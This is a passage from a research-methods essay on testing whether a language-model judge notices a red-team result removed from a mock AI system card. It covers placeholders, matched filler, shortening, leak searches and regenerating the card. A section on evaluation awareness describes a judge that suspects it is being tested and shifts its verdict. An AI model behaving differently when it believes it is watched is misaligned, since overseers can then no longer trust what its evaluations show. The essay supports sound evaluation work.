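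In a mock card, a numbered heading with "[redacted]" and a brief reason in a footnote would therefore look realistic, while a "missing line" tag or a row of underlines wouldn't. Keeping the words "Red-team test" in the heading would reveal more than Anthropic does in its appendix, but without them the judge wouldn't know which evidence was missing.

The Opus 5 card also has precedents for "not conducted" (the skipped expert red-teaming) and "pending" (the promised bug-bounty results). Anthropic explains both in full sentences, so a bare "Pending" under a heading might still look odd.

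Whether a redaction looks natural also depends on the role the prompt gives the judge. Anthropic lets an internal review team and some outside reviewers read the unredacted sabotage report, and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. A judge asked to decide on release would expect the same access. If the researcher gives it a card with the red-team result redacted, it might refuse simply because it has received the public version. "Pending" fits that role better, since a decision-maker may well see a draft before all the results are in.

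The same reports show that numbering gaps aren't always a sign of tampering. Anthropic's 2026 risk report skips from section 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9 without explanation, and refers to an Appendix 7.12 although its appendices end at 7.9. Ordinary editing could explain both. A judge used to such documents might ignore a jump in the numbering of a mock card, so a placeholder that only repairs the numbering may achieve little.

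### Could a marker make the judge suspect a test?

An unnatural placeholder could change the verdict by making the judge suspect that the card is part of an experiment, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a list of prompt features that can trigger it, including rigid, test-like formatting and resemblance to well-known benchmarks. As the title indicates, larger models rely less on format and more on context. A large model may therefore become suspicious even if the placeholder looks professional when the situation itself makes little sense, such as when a company asks for a release decision but hides the main result from the decision-maker.

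A judge that suspects a test of caution might refuse a card it would otherwise have approved, or it might treat the release as imaginary and approve more freely. Nobody seems to have measured how much suspicion placeholders raise, and a mock card may raise some even when nothing is missing.

The researcher can check the judge's explanations for signs of suspicion. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a rubric for this. Any explicit mention of a possible test or artificial scenario, even a tentative one, counts as moderate awareness, and more confident statements score higher. If the judge mentions a test in 4% of runs on the complete card and 20% of runs on the marked one, the marker probably aroused suspicion. Equal rates are weaker evidence that it did not, because a judge may suspect a test without saying so.

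### Why marked and silent deletions don't belong together

After a silent deletion, approval depends on whether the judge notices the gap and how much the gap then matters to its decision. A placeholder makes the gap obvious, so approval depends instead on how the judge treats a gap that the developer admits to and how it assesses the stated reason. Because the two arms measure different things, an average of their results may not measure either one.

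Suppose the judge approves the complete card in 80% of runs, the silently cut card in 77%, and the card marked "withheld for security" in 52%. Pooling equal numbers of runs from the two cut cards gives an approval rate of 64.5%, a drop of 15.5 points. If three-quarters of the runs come from the marked card, the drop becomes about 22 points, even though the judge's behavior is the same. Both pooled figures hide how little this judge reacts to a silent omission, which lowers approval by only 3 points.

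The placeholder makes the gap visible, but it also indicates that the developer chose to hide a result, so the 25-point difference between the two cut cards can't be attributed to visibility alone. An empty section comes closer to isolating visibility, although it may suggest an unfinished draft. Results for different placeholders shouldn't be pooled, because a judge could sensibly wait when a result is pending and refuse when it is withheld, and a combined "placeholder" rate would conceal that difference.

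A placeholder is the right choice for studying gaps that developers disclose, such as the tests that Mowshowitz found listed without results in Google's and Anthropic's cards. A researcher who wants to know whether a judge would catch an undisclosed omission has to leave the gap unmarked.

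## Can filler text restore the length without adding a new signal?

Removing the whole red-team component shortens the invented card by 690 words, and a placeholder restores only about ten of them. A researcher can replace the rest with filler that adds no evidence bearing on the decision. But even filler can add a signal, because the judge reads it as part of the developer's report and may find it reassuring, worrying or out of place.

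### Four kinds of filler

| Filler | Example | What it holds constant | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description of the product | File types and display settings | Length, subject and style | The judge's picture of the product |
| Restatement | A second summary of the four remaining results | Length and the facts in the card | The remaining reassurance appears twice |
| Evidence on an unrelated risk | A test of electricity use | Length, figures, tables and number of tests | The card gains a new result |
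| Text from another domain | An encyclopedia article about canals | Length and the safety evidence | The card stops reading like one document |

Neutral product description is usually the best filler, because real cards contain it too. But some ordinary features matter for safety. If the filler mentions that the assistant can run code or remember earlier conversations, it gives the judge information about new ways the assistant could be misused. Mentioning file types or display settings is less risky.

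Restatement adds no facts, but if the refusal test went well, the judge reads that result twice. *Faithful or Fabricated?* describes an experiment that padded one of two answers with fluent but redundant text. With an ordinary prompt, this moved about 4% to 11% of outcomes toward the side the padding favoured, across five families of open models. One alternative prompt raised the range to 9% to 14%, and another cut it to 2% or less. Other judges penalise wordiness, so it is hard to predict which way a restatement would push the verdict.

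Evidence on an unrelated risk best matches the form of the deleted section. For example, a test of electricity use can have 200 trials, two graders and a table of results. However, measuring electricity use may make the developer look careful in general, and the card still contains five tests. A judge that roughly counts tests would hardly react to the swap, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the judge ignores missing safety evidence.

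An article about canals contains no information about the assistant or its developer, but any capable judge will see that it doesn't belong. The judge may conclude that it is looking at a corrupted file or a test. Unrelated text is therefore more useful as an extreme comparison case than as the main filler.

### Irrelevant text can change the answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, gave five small open models incomplete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", with and without unrelated text in front. They measured how much the added text changed the logit of the correct answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities.

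In their example, adding "Computers are useful" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. The word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8 despite containing nothing about Germany, presumably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give. A favourable result on an unrelated risk could conceivably work the same way in a system card, by setting a pattern of passed tests.

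Across all the factual questions, a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) lowered the correct answer's score in all five models, by 0.5 to 1.9 on average. A short prefix lowered it in four models and raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

A lower score doesn't always make an answer less likely, because the scores of rival answers can fall too. The answer's lead over its strongest rival is more informative, and the long paragraph reduced it by 0.7 to 1.3. For Llama 3.1 8B the lead shrank by 1.2, which multiplies the answer's odds against that rival by *e*^−1.2, or about 0.3. An answer the model had favoured by 9 to 1 would be ahead by 2.7 to 1.

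A large judge may not be affected as strongly, for several reasons. The five models are base models, which continue a text and have had no training as assistants. They answered with the next word, while a judge can reason before giving a verdict. The effect also levelled off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, and the invented card already has 600 words on intended uses, so adding more such text may have little effect. A release decision also has no single correct word whose score could fall.

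Size alone doesn't seem to be enough to protect a model from irrelevant text. When Kukreja and colleagues tested larger models on maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 40.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 90.0% to 84.0%.

### A push toward "no"

An approval test requires a yes-or-no answer, and irrelevant text may bias that answer. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four small models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated Wikipedia passage. In most settings, the passage made the models answer "yes" less often.

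They describe the shift with a decision margin, *m* = log P(yes) − log P(no), which is positive when "yes" is more probable than "no". Adding irrelevant text changed the margin to roughly *am* + *b*. For the model LLaVA on one set of questions, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. The new margin is zero when the old one is 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, which corresponds to an 87% probability of "yes" against "no". A "yes" answer with a lower probability than that would tend to become a "no".

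If a judge of system cards behaved like this, filler would lower approval, just as missing evidence does. The researcher would then blame the missing red-team test for a drop that the filler caused.

The effect was usually larger when Wang and colleagues introduced the passage as possibly related to the image. In the most extreme case, Qwen2-VL-7B's share of "yes" answers fell by 2.8 points without that introduction and by 41.7 points with it. Filler in a system card doesn't need such an introduction, because its place in the card already suggests that it is relevant. However, the models tested have at most eight billion parameters and were judging pictures, so these results can't be used to estimate the size of the shift for a system card.

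### Less checking, more confidence

In more recent models, irrelevant text can shorten the reasoning that comes before an answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad maths problems. The average reasoning of gpt-oss-120b shrank from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell less, from 82.8% to 80.3%. Unrelated problems earlier in the same conversation usually shortened the reasoning too.

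Most of the lost reasoning came after the model had found a first answer, when it would normally check its work. In a separate test, Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B continue its own nearly finished reasoning with different amounts of text from Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. The model stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens, and 46% with about 16,000. It was also more confident in the same reasoning when the plays were present. When it mentioned the plays in its reasoning, it briefly dismissed them as irrelevant.

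A judge that checks less may not detect that the red-team test is missing, and so may approve more often. Filler could therefore bias the experiment either toward approval or toward "no".

Length can hurt a model's performance even without distracting content. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated a problem from its question with blank space, and then with tokens masked so that the model couldn't attend to them. Llama 3.1 8B lost 11 percentage points on multiple-choice questions across many subjects with 3,750 masked tokens, and 21 points with 30,000. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task with up to 30,000 blank tokens. The results for Claude are hard to use because the figures for two different tasks are identical, which looks like a copying error.

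All these experiments compare a short prompt with a much longer one. In the invented card, the filler adds 690 words to the remaining 5,310, which restores the complete card's length of 6,000 words. Comparing the refilled card with the complete one should therefore largely cancel any effect of total length, although the refilled card still has more irrelevant text.

Sometimes irrelevant text makes no visible difference. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language-model judges were 45.0% accurate with no explanation, 47.9% with a real explanation and 45.8% with a placebo explanation. There were 120 answers without an explanation and 240 in each of the other two groups, which gives a standard error of roughly 5.6 percentage points for a difference from the no-explanation group. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a shift of several points.

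Results for one judge may not apply to another, even one from the same developer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) placed legal questions between two blocks of 10 or 30 filler sentences. The filler affected three OpenAI models to different degrees, and the same change to the prompt sometimes improved one model's results and worsened another's. The researcher should therefore test the filler on the judge used in the experiment.

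### Matching filler to the red-team section

The sentences in that legal test contained no instructions, legal terms or numbers. That made them more clearly irrelevant, but in a system card it would leave a conspicuous block of prose without figures. A closer match takes more work:

1. Count the tokens, headings, tables, numerals and hedging words (such as "may" and "might") in the deleted section, using the judge's own tokenizer.
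2. Decide how far the filler may differ on each count before writing any of it.
3. Write about a neutral subject and put the text where the deleted section was.
4. Replace the shorter passages elsewhere in the card.
5. Search the filler for words that could hint at the deleted result.
6. Ask readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment to rate the filler for relevance and reassurance.

The table applies the first three steps to the red-team section, with invented counts and a filler section about file types.

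| Feature | Red-team section | Allowed range | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 600 | 588 to 612 | 610 | 596 |
| Tokens | 840 | 823 to 857 | 790 | 846 |
| Headings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tables | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Numerals per 100 words | 7.0 | 6.0 to 8.0 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Hedging words per 100 words | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The first draft has enough words but is 50 tokens short, because figures and tables use more tokens per word than ordinary prose. Adding a table of file types and size limits makes up most of the shortfall. The allowed ranges are somewhat arbitrary, but setting them in advance stops the researcher from choosing whichever draft gives the more interesting result.

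A single filler sentence can also closely match the one it replaces. Suppose the deleted section includes the sentence "The filter stopped 194 of 200 attacks, though attackers with more than 2 days might have done better." The filler could use "The assistant reads 14 file types up to 200 megabytes, though scans over 50 pages might load slowly." Both have 18 words, three numerals and one hedging word.

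Writing that the assistant opened 194 of 200 sample files correctly would be a mistake. The counts are similar, but a 97% success rate could make the whole product look reliable. The hedges aren't equivalent either, because the one in the filler is only about a delay.

The researcher needs to treat the six shorter passages individually. Suppose that the two sentences in the executive summary have 45 words, the three cross-references have 27 and the line in the closing risk judgement has 18. The researcher can write two summary sentences about file types and put three pointers to the new section wherever they fit, such as in the section on intended uses. The closing line has no neutral equivalent, because a risk judgement about file types would make no sense. Without that line, and with the new section 4 words short, the refilled card has 5,978 words, which is 22 words (about 0.4%) fewer than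 the complete card.

Kukreja and colleagues automatically screened their longer filler paragraphs, rejecting any that contained the answer, the subject of the question, other valid answers or subjects of the same kind, or a word close in meaning to the answer. For the invented card, a similar screen would reject paragraphs containing words such as "filter", "attack" and "blocked", or their near-synonyms.

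If a language model writes the filler, its output needs checking too. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) describes an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote comments to remove profanity, but about 6% of the new comments still contained some. In one version of the design, people had written all the comments with profanity and the model had written all the ones without it, so a judge comparing the two groups might be reacting to who wrote the comments. The same problem arises if a person writes the mock card and a model writes the filler, so one author should write both.

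### Checking that readers find it neutral

The last step is to have people check that the filler is neutral, because counting words can't establish this. The researcher could mix the filler with real sections of the card and ask people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much each passage matters for deciding whether to release the assistant. They would also rate whether the passage makes release seem more or less safe, with 4 meaning neither. The researcher might accept filler with an average relevance rating below 2.5 and an average safety rating between 3.5 and 4.5.

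A handful of readers isn't enough. If 16 readers give an average reassurance rating of 4.2, with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval is about 3.7 to 4.7. The average doesn't differ significantly from neutral, but the filler could still be too reassuring. With 64 readers and the same average and standard deviation, the interval is about 3.95 to 4.45, which is within the limits.

Readers should also see the whole refilled card and say whether any section seems out of place, because a neutral passage can still look strange next to an audit for deceptive behaviour. People and language models may react differently, so the researcher should also ask the judge the rating questions, in runs separate from the approval test.

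### Sampling many fillers

A single filler may have a quirk that neither the counts nor the readers reveal. Survey researchers have the same difficulty when they choose a text for a control group to read. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that published studies used such placebo texts inconsistently. A placebo is supposed to account for the effects of incidental features of an experiment. Researchers seldom know exactly what those effects are, so Porter and Velez recommend averaging over many placebos instead of relying on one.

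Porter and Velez used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate 5,000 placebo texts, and ran two experiments with 2,975 participants in total. Their survey software filled in the placebo group's text from a variable field, so participants could read different ones. One of the texts under study argued that forgiving student loans would harm the economy.

The same approach would help with system cards. Suppose the effects of different fillers on approval vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the true approval rate is about 75%. Running one filler 400 times leaves a standard error of about 5.4 points, and extra runs would never bring it below 5. Running 40 fillers ten times each also takes 400 runs but reduces the standard error to about 2.3 points.

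Averaging across fillers doesn't help if they all bias the result in the same direction. Forty descriptions of convenient features might all make the product sound well made, and averaging wouldn't remove that effect. Crabtree and Marx, in *Improving Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, tested GPT-2 as a source of placebos and advise caution. Random news-like text would also look out of place in a mock card. It would be better to draw the 40 fillers from several neutral subjects and put each one through the matching procedure before the experiment starts.

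### What should replace a removed part?

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks face a similar choice. To find out how much a model relies on a piece of information, they often remove it and see how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods of explaining a model do this. The methods differ in three respects, including how they remove the information.

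The same question arises when researchers disable one component inside a network, because later parts still need a value from it and the researchers must supply a replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) attributes the resulting damage to deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing, which is the effect of false or contradictory information that the replacement adds. To measure the component's importance, researchers should count only the damage from deletion.

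Several common replacements have rough equivalents in a system card:

- A zero is like a blank section.
- The component's average value is like standard wording that could appear in any card.
- The value from a random other input is like a section copied from another developer's card.
- The value from a nearly identical input, which lacks only the relevant fact, is like the red-team section with the filter changed to a spell checker. This keeps almost every word, but it also keeps the 97% success rate.

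Li and Janson instead propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the median component, the constant did only 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as values from random inputs and 33% as much as the average value. They attribute the extra damage from the other replacements to spoofing, since all of the replacements remove the same information. They also concede that some spoofing may remain because every possible value may give the network some information, which is probably true of filler text too.

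A researcher could borrow this idea by trying many fillers and keeping the one that changes approval least. With only one card, the one chosen might be the most reassuring filler, which would make up for the missing 194 out of 200 and hide the effect of losing it. Li and Janson avoid this by using the same constant for every input, so the constant can't carry information about any particular input. For system cards, the researcher would have to use the same filler in many cards, including some in which the filter had failed its test. A reassuring filler would then do badly on the cards that had lost an unfavourable result.

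### When to shorten the complete card instead

The researcher can also equalise the lengths by shortening the complete card to 5,310 words. They could delete 690 words that have no bearing on safety, such as the 600-word section on intended uses and 90 words of other product description. The cut card keeps those words, and the complete card keeps the red-team test. As with padding, each card then has 690 words that the other lacks, but the researcher doesn't have to write a new section that fits the card, because the neutral text was already part of it.

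Tighter wording avoids even that difference in content. The complete card has 5,310 words outside the red-team component. The researcher could express the same facts in 4,620 words, so that the complete card, including the 690-word component, is as long as the card without it. However, the shared text would then be 13% shorter in the complete card, and might sound more confident or more technical.

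Shortening is better when the card contains plenty of irrelevant text, or when readers keep rating the filler as reassuring or out of place. It also avoids adding irrelevant text to the prompt, which helps with small judges that long inputs easily confuse. Padding is better when nearly every passage bears on safety, because shortening would remove evidence from the complete card. It is also better when the red-team result depends on context that the shortened card would lose, such as a statement that the assistant will answer questions from the public.

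Shortening changes the baseline, so the researcher has to measure approval of the shortened complete card instead of reusing the 80% from the 6,000-word version.

A researcher who is still writing the mock card can avoid much of the problem by making the red-team component shorter. If the component has 150 words in its own section and 40 in other passages, removing all of it shortens a 5,500-word card by only 3.5%. But it still needs enough detail for the result to be meaningful evidence, or the judge may have little reason to notice that it is missing.

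## How can traces of a removed result be found?

A leak is a passage that still states or implies a result after the researcher has tried to remove it. Filler and length matching don't help with leaks. If the executive summary of the invented card still gives the red-team result, the judge has the evidence the experiment is supposed to withhold.

### Three kinds of leak

A full restatement repeats the result elsewhere, in the same or different words. A fragment gives part of the result, or shows that the test took place. An implication is a conclusion that only the removed result could support.

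| Passage left in the cut card | Kind of leak | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| "The filter stopped 194 of 200 attacks" | Full restatement | The exact result |
| "The filter stopped nearly every attack" | Full restatement | The result, less precisely |
| "Two experts graded each answer, as in the red-team test" | Fragment | A red-team test took place |
| "Outside experts helped with two of the five tests", in a card with four | Fragment | One test is missing |
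| "The filter needs no further work before release" | Implication | The filter probably did well in a test |

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the study of clinical notes described earlier, uses similar categories for restatements and fragments but has none for implications. An implication only lets a reader infer a fact, and Fox and colleagues didn't want to delete unrelated medical content by treating it as a statement of the fact. A researcher editing a system card can't ignore implications, because the judge may rely most on the closing risk judgement.

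In 55 of the 61 notes where a full restatement survived, it was under a different heading from the deleted statement. Fragments stayed under the same heading in 49 of 87 cases. A researcher who rereads only the text around the deleted section will therefore tend to find fragments and miss restatements.

### How a leftover claim can change the verdict

Suppose the approval rate is 80% for the complete card and would be 72% after a clean removal. If the summary still contains the sentence "The filter stopped nearly every attack", the judge may treat it as evidence. If it does, approval stays near 80%, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the red-team test doesn't affect the judge's decision. This is plausible because exaggerated praise swayed the paper-reviewing model mentioned earlier.

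The same sentence could also lower approval below 72% if the judge questions it as an unsupported claim. The researcher would then overestimate how well the judge notices missing evidence.

It is unclear which effect is more common. The medical judges did little better than chance when a restatement survived, but they also had the transcript, which confirmed the restatement, so they had no reason to call it unsupported. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that leftover claims seldom arouse suspicion.

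### Removing facts from clinical notes

Fox and colleagues document their removals in unusual detail. They first mapped where each note stated each fact, using one model to locate the statements and a model from another family to check them. Of the 1,791 facts they found, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. Important facts were repeated more often. Among the details that an AI scribe could plausibly get wrong, about half of those graded critical appeared more than once.

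They then planned 277 removals. In 126 they tried to delete a fact everywhere, and in 151 they deleted its main statement but deliberately left another mention. Software could make 104 of the removals with no further editing. Most of the others needed repairs to punctuation or to a neighbouring clause that no longer made sense. One removal, for example, left "onset Sunday evening.; nausea settling."

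Automatic checks confirmed that each edit only deleted text and that the mapped statements of other facts were still there. Two models from different families then read the notes, with a third reading to settle disagreements. For a complete removal, they had to answer four questions:

1. Is the fact absent from the whole note, including paraphrases and partial mentions?
2. Did every deleted passage state that fact?
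3. Does the note still record every other fact?
4. Does it read like a note that never contained the fact?

Only 71 of the 126 complete removals passed. Of the 55 that failed, 29 still contained the fact in some form, 28 read unnaturally, 18 had lost another fact, and 15 had lost a passage that didn't state the fact. Some failed for more than one reason. The automatic checks had rejected only five of the 126, so finding nearly all of these failures took a reader who could follow the meaning.

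The partial removals did better, with 114 of 151 passing, probably because they didn't require finding every mention. Unnatural wording was a problem in 29 of the 37 that failed.

Some of the failures came from badly chosen targets, such as "the past surgical and medical history", which covers several facts, so it is unclear which passages belong to it. Fox and colleagues call this the biggest identified cause of the failures and suggest choosing single statements as targets. The red-team component has the same problem because it includes the number of attacks, the number stopped, the graders, the two-day limit and the comparison with an older filter. The researcher should list these separately and check that each one is gone.

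Even the checked map was incomplete. According to the map, each partial removal left exactly one mention of the fact, but the reading models found more than one in 71 of the 151 notes. The definition of a mention may explain part of the difference, because the two model families sometimes differed on whether a surviving fragment counted as one.

Researchers can also be too confident in their own edits. In an earlier version of the dataset, Fox and colleagues suspected that a bookkeeping rule had excluded 36 good removals. They changed the rule and rechecked these and four others, but only two of the 40 passed. One of the supposedly clean notes still contained a statement that the findings pointed to a problem in the chest wall.

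Fox and colleagues discarded every removal that failed and repaired none. This approach requires many mock cards, since someone with only one has to keep editing it. The results successfully removed this way will be ones that little else in the card depends on. Fox and colleagues warn of this selection effect in their own data, where the facts that could be removed completely are an unrepresentative sample.

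### Map the passages that depend on the result

The researcher first checks the cut card against the list of dependent passages made when writing the mock card. Each entry should give the passage's location, its exact words, and the fact it depends on.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate map in *Beyond Imitation* to plant contradictions in 257 conference papers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each paper into a graph that linked its claims, evidence and methods, with an exact quotation for every item. In a graph of the invented card, the links from the red-team result would lead to the closing risk judgement. The researcher can also search the card for the quotations and discard any that the model made up.

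Sentences that depend on a result without repeating it are the hardest to find. In *EditPropBench*, Kruthof (2026) asked models to change one fact in an artificial research paper and revise everything that depended on it. On average, about 16 sentences depended on the changed fact. In one paper, the edit reduced a dataset from 215 documents to 80, so the description "neither tiny nor sprawling" no longer fitted. The equivalent in the invented card might be "a mature safeguard".

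The best of five models correctly revised 70.5% of such loosely worded sentences, and the worst revised 14.8%. Asking the best model to plan its changes first lowered its score to 55.5%. Kruthof can't explain the drop, but the plan may have left out sentences that needed changing. Revising sentences is also harder than listing them, so these scores may understate how well a model could list them. Relying on a single model's list would still be risky.

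Real papers contain these sentences too. Kruthof used a model to search 199 recent papers on language processing for descriptions that rest on a number, such as "large-scale", and it found them in 74.

Deleting every passage on the map removes the known leaks, but any leak not on the map is still in the card.

### Search for numbers, names and references

Next, the researcher searches the cut card for anything specific to the deleted component. For the red-team test this includes:

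- the figures 194, 200 and 97%, and also the 6 attacks that succeeded and the corresponding 3%;
- the older filter's 171 out of 200;
- "red-team", "attack", "bypass" and similar words;
- the numbers of the deleted section and table;
- counts such as "five tests", in words and in digits.

A person has to check each match, because some are legitimate. For example, the card may describe the filter in its safeguards section, or another test may also have 200 questions.

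Researchers who edit text in bulk automate checks like these. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), each rewrite has to pass five automatic checks. One confirms that no word for a profession remains, and another confirms that the editing model hasn't introduced a banned substitute. The edited text must also have between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the original. That range is too wide to control length here, because the cut card has 0.885 times as many words as the complete one and would pass without filler.

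A search that finds nothing shows only that none of the listed words and numbers remain. When Kruthof tried find-and-replace on a mixture of easy and hard sentences, it handled 75% of those that depended on the edited fact. It handled none of the loosely worded ones, but only because that group consisted of sentences that simple substitution can't fix.

### Ask questions that only the removed result answers

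Researchers can use a model to look for leaks they didn't think to search for. They give it the card with the result removed and ask what share of attacks the filter stopped, with four ranges to choose from. They could also ask whether the new filter did better than the old one, or how long the attackers had.

A correct answer may be a guess, so the researcher also asks the questions with no document. The researcher asks them with the complete card too, because if the model can't answer from that, its answers from the cut card aren't very informative. Suppose the model picks the right range in 99% of 200 runs with the complete card, 39% with the cut card and 35% with no document. The cut card beats no document by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to 13. These results don't demonstrate a leak, but a test of this size could easily miss one that helps in a tenth of runs.

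A model may do better than guessing without a leak because it can infer the filter's quality from the other results. To check for this, the researcher should ask the model to quote the passage behind its answer. A quotation from the refusal test suggests an ordinary inference, while one from the closing risk judgement suggests a leak.

Each question needs a new conversation that contains no other version of the card. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* reports a test in which a model that had too little of one paper's text took material from the abstract of another paper in the same batch. A model could similarly take the removed result from a complete card in the same conversation.

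A model that does no better than guessing has failed to recover the answers to these particular questions, but a stronger model might succeed. The card might also give a favourable impression of the filter in ways that the questions don't test.

### Train a classifier to spot the difference

The researcher can also train a simple classifier to predict which version of a card a passage comes from. The idea comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build a dataset, researchers show workers a first sentence, the premise, and ask them to write a second, the hypothesis, for each label.

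*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that an off-the-shelf text classifier predicted labels much better than chance from the hypothesis alone, though the label should be impossible to work out without the premise. The workers' wording had revealed the labels, and such patterns are called annotation artifacts. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended it for all future ones.

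Text written by language models can be even easier to classify. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three models write hypotheses from the instructions given to human workers. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 86% to 96% of the time on the models' text and 72% on the human-written text, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of the hypotheses it wrote to contradict a premise.

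A classifier given whole system cards would tell the original from the edited version by whether the red-team section is present. The researcher should therefore give it only the rest of the text and test it on cards that weren't in its training data. If the researcher only deleted passages, the remaining text is identical in both versions and the classifier can't do better than chance. The check is useful only when someone has rewritten sentences around the cuts, added filler or regenerated the card.

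This classifier won't find a forgotten summary sentence, because the sentence is in both versions. To find leaks of the result, the researcher can write a few hundred mock cards in which the filter passes its red-team test in a random half and fails in the rest. After removing the component from every card, the researcher trains a different classifier to predict whether the filter passed. Because the results were assigned at random, the other tests can't help predict them, so reliably scoring above 50% on new cards means that some trace of the result remains.

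Being able to tell the versions apart doesn't prove that the judge's verdict depends on the same clues. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point about language inference. Models that saw both sentences could have relied on the artifacts, but they often used the premise to overcome them. The paper concludes that a high score from part of the input is only a warning sign.

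A classifier can also miss an obvious clue if it sees only part of the text. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the two words together revealed the label. Real data can have the same problem. On an existing dataset, their classifier was right 70.1% of the time from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise.

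The phrase "all five tests" could reveal that a result was removed from the invented card. The phrase is in the introduction of both versions, so a classifier that reads only introductions can't use it to tell them apart. But a judge that reads the whole cut card can detect the omission by counting only four tests.

### Have people read the card

Finally, people who haven't seen the complete card read the edited version and mark any sentence that refers to something absent, contradicts another passage or doesn't follow from the sentence before. They shouldn't know that anything is missing, because readers who are looking for a cut will probably also mark places where nothing was removed.

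Automatic edits often disturb the flow of a text. Human raters judged 50 contradictions that Teo and colleagues had planted and found that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A contradiction is bound to fit less well than a deletion, so the share of poor fits should be lower for careful deletions.

In a second round, readers can try to detect the editing directly. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) describes a blinded test in which people judged which of two versions of a text had been revised. To catch careless participants, the test included a pair of identical texts and a pair in which one text reversed the result. Readers of a mock card could compare short passages from places where the researcher cut text with untouched passages from elsewhere in the card.

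A few examples aren't enough to establish that an editing method is safe. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, one author checked ten papers for each type of edit that was supposed to leave the content unchanged, and found no problems. If a quarter of the edits were faulty, a sample of ten would still contain no faulty edits about 6% of the time.

Human readers are good at noticing a sentence that refers to a missing table but much worse at noticing patterns across many cards. Feng and colleagues point out that people examine examples one at a time, while some artifacts are visible only in the dataset as a whole. Someone reading a single card cannot tell, for example, that the filler in 200 cards always begins with the same phrase.

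An edit that removes one trace of the result can introduce another. If the researcher rewrites the closing risk judgement after a person has read the document, they need to repeat the searches and questions on the new sentence.

### Delete passages or regenerate the whole card?

The researcher can avoid most of this searching by writing the card from a table of facts. They produce the cut version by deleting the red-team rows and having a language model write the whole card again from the remaining rows. The result isn't in the model's input, so the model can't restate it or refer to a deleted section.

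The table can still contain traces of the removed result. If one row says that misuse risk is low, and that judgement rested on the red-team test, the new card will contain an unsupported conclusion, as a badly edited card would. The researcher has to remove or revise every row that depends on the deleted ones. The new card still needs checking, because the model may invent a red-team test or say that the developer didn't run one.

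The main drawback of regeneration is that it changes the wording throughout. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, language-model reviewers gave higher scores to reworded abstracts, although human readers thought the research content was essentially the same. If a regenerated card gets less approval than the original, the cause may be the missing test or weaker writing.

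Generating many cards from each version of the table would average out only accidental differences, as with filler. A model with fewer facts to report might describe the remaining tests at greater length or in vaguer terms, and it would do so in every card.

Having a model delete the relevant text is a compromise. Xu and colleagues used this method to remove ablation studies (experiments that switch off part of a system to see how much it contributes) from research papers. They gave a model one section at a time and told it to remove everything related to the study. This should leave unrelated passages mostly intact, but a model that sees only the closing section of a system card may leave in "misuse risk is low" because the test behind that claim is described elsewhere.

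Deletion is easiest when the text was designed for it. In the maths problems in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, the text to change was one sentence stating an opinion, so the researchers could replace or remove it exactly. Other texts needed a model to rewrite them.

Kruthof's method for building the artificial papers would suit a mock card. A program first writes simple sentences from a set of linked facts and records which facts each sentence depends on. A language model then rewrites the sentences in more natural prose, and checks confirm that the required values are still there. A researcher could generate a complete card this way, then delete the sentences linked to the red-team test and leave the rest unchanged.

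The researcher needs to check the links after the rewrite, because the model might add a phrase such as "like the other safeguards". Sentences that depend on several results also need a second version for the cut card, where "all five tests support release" becomes "all four tests support release". The researcher can write these versions before running the experiment, or avoid such sentences.

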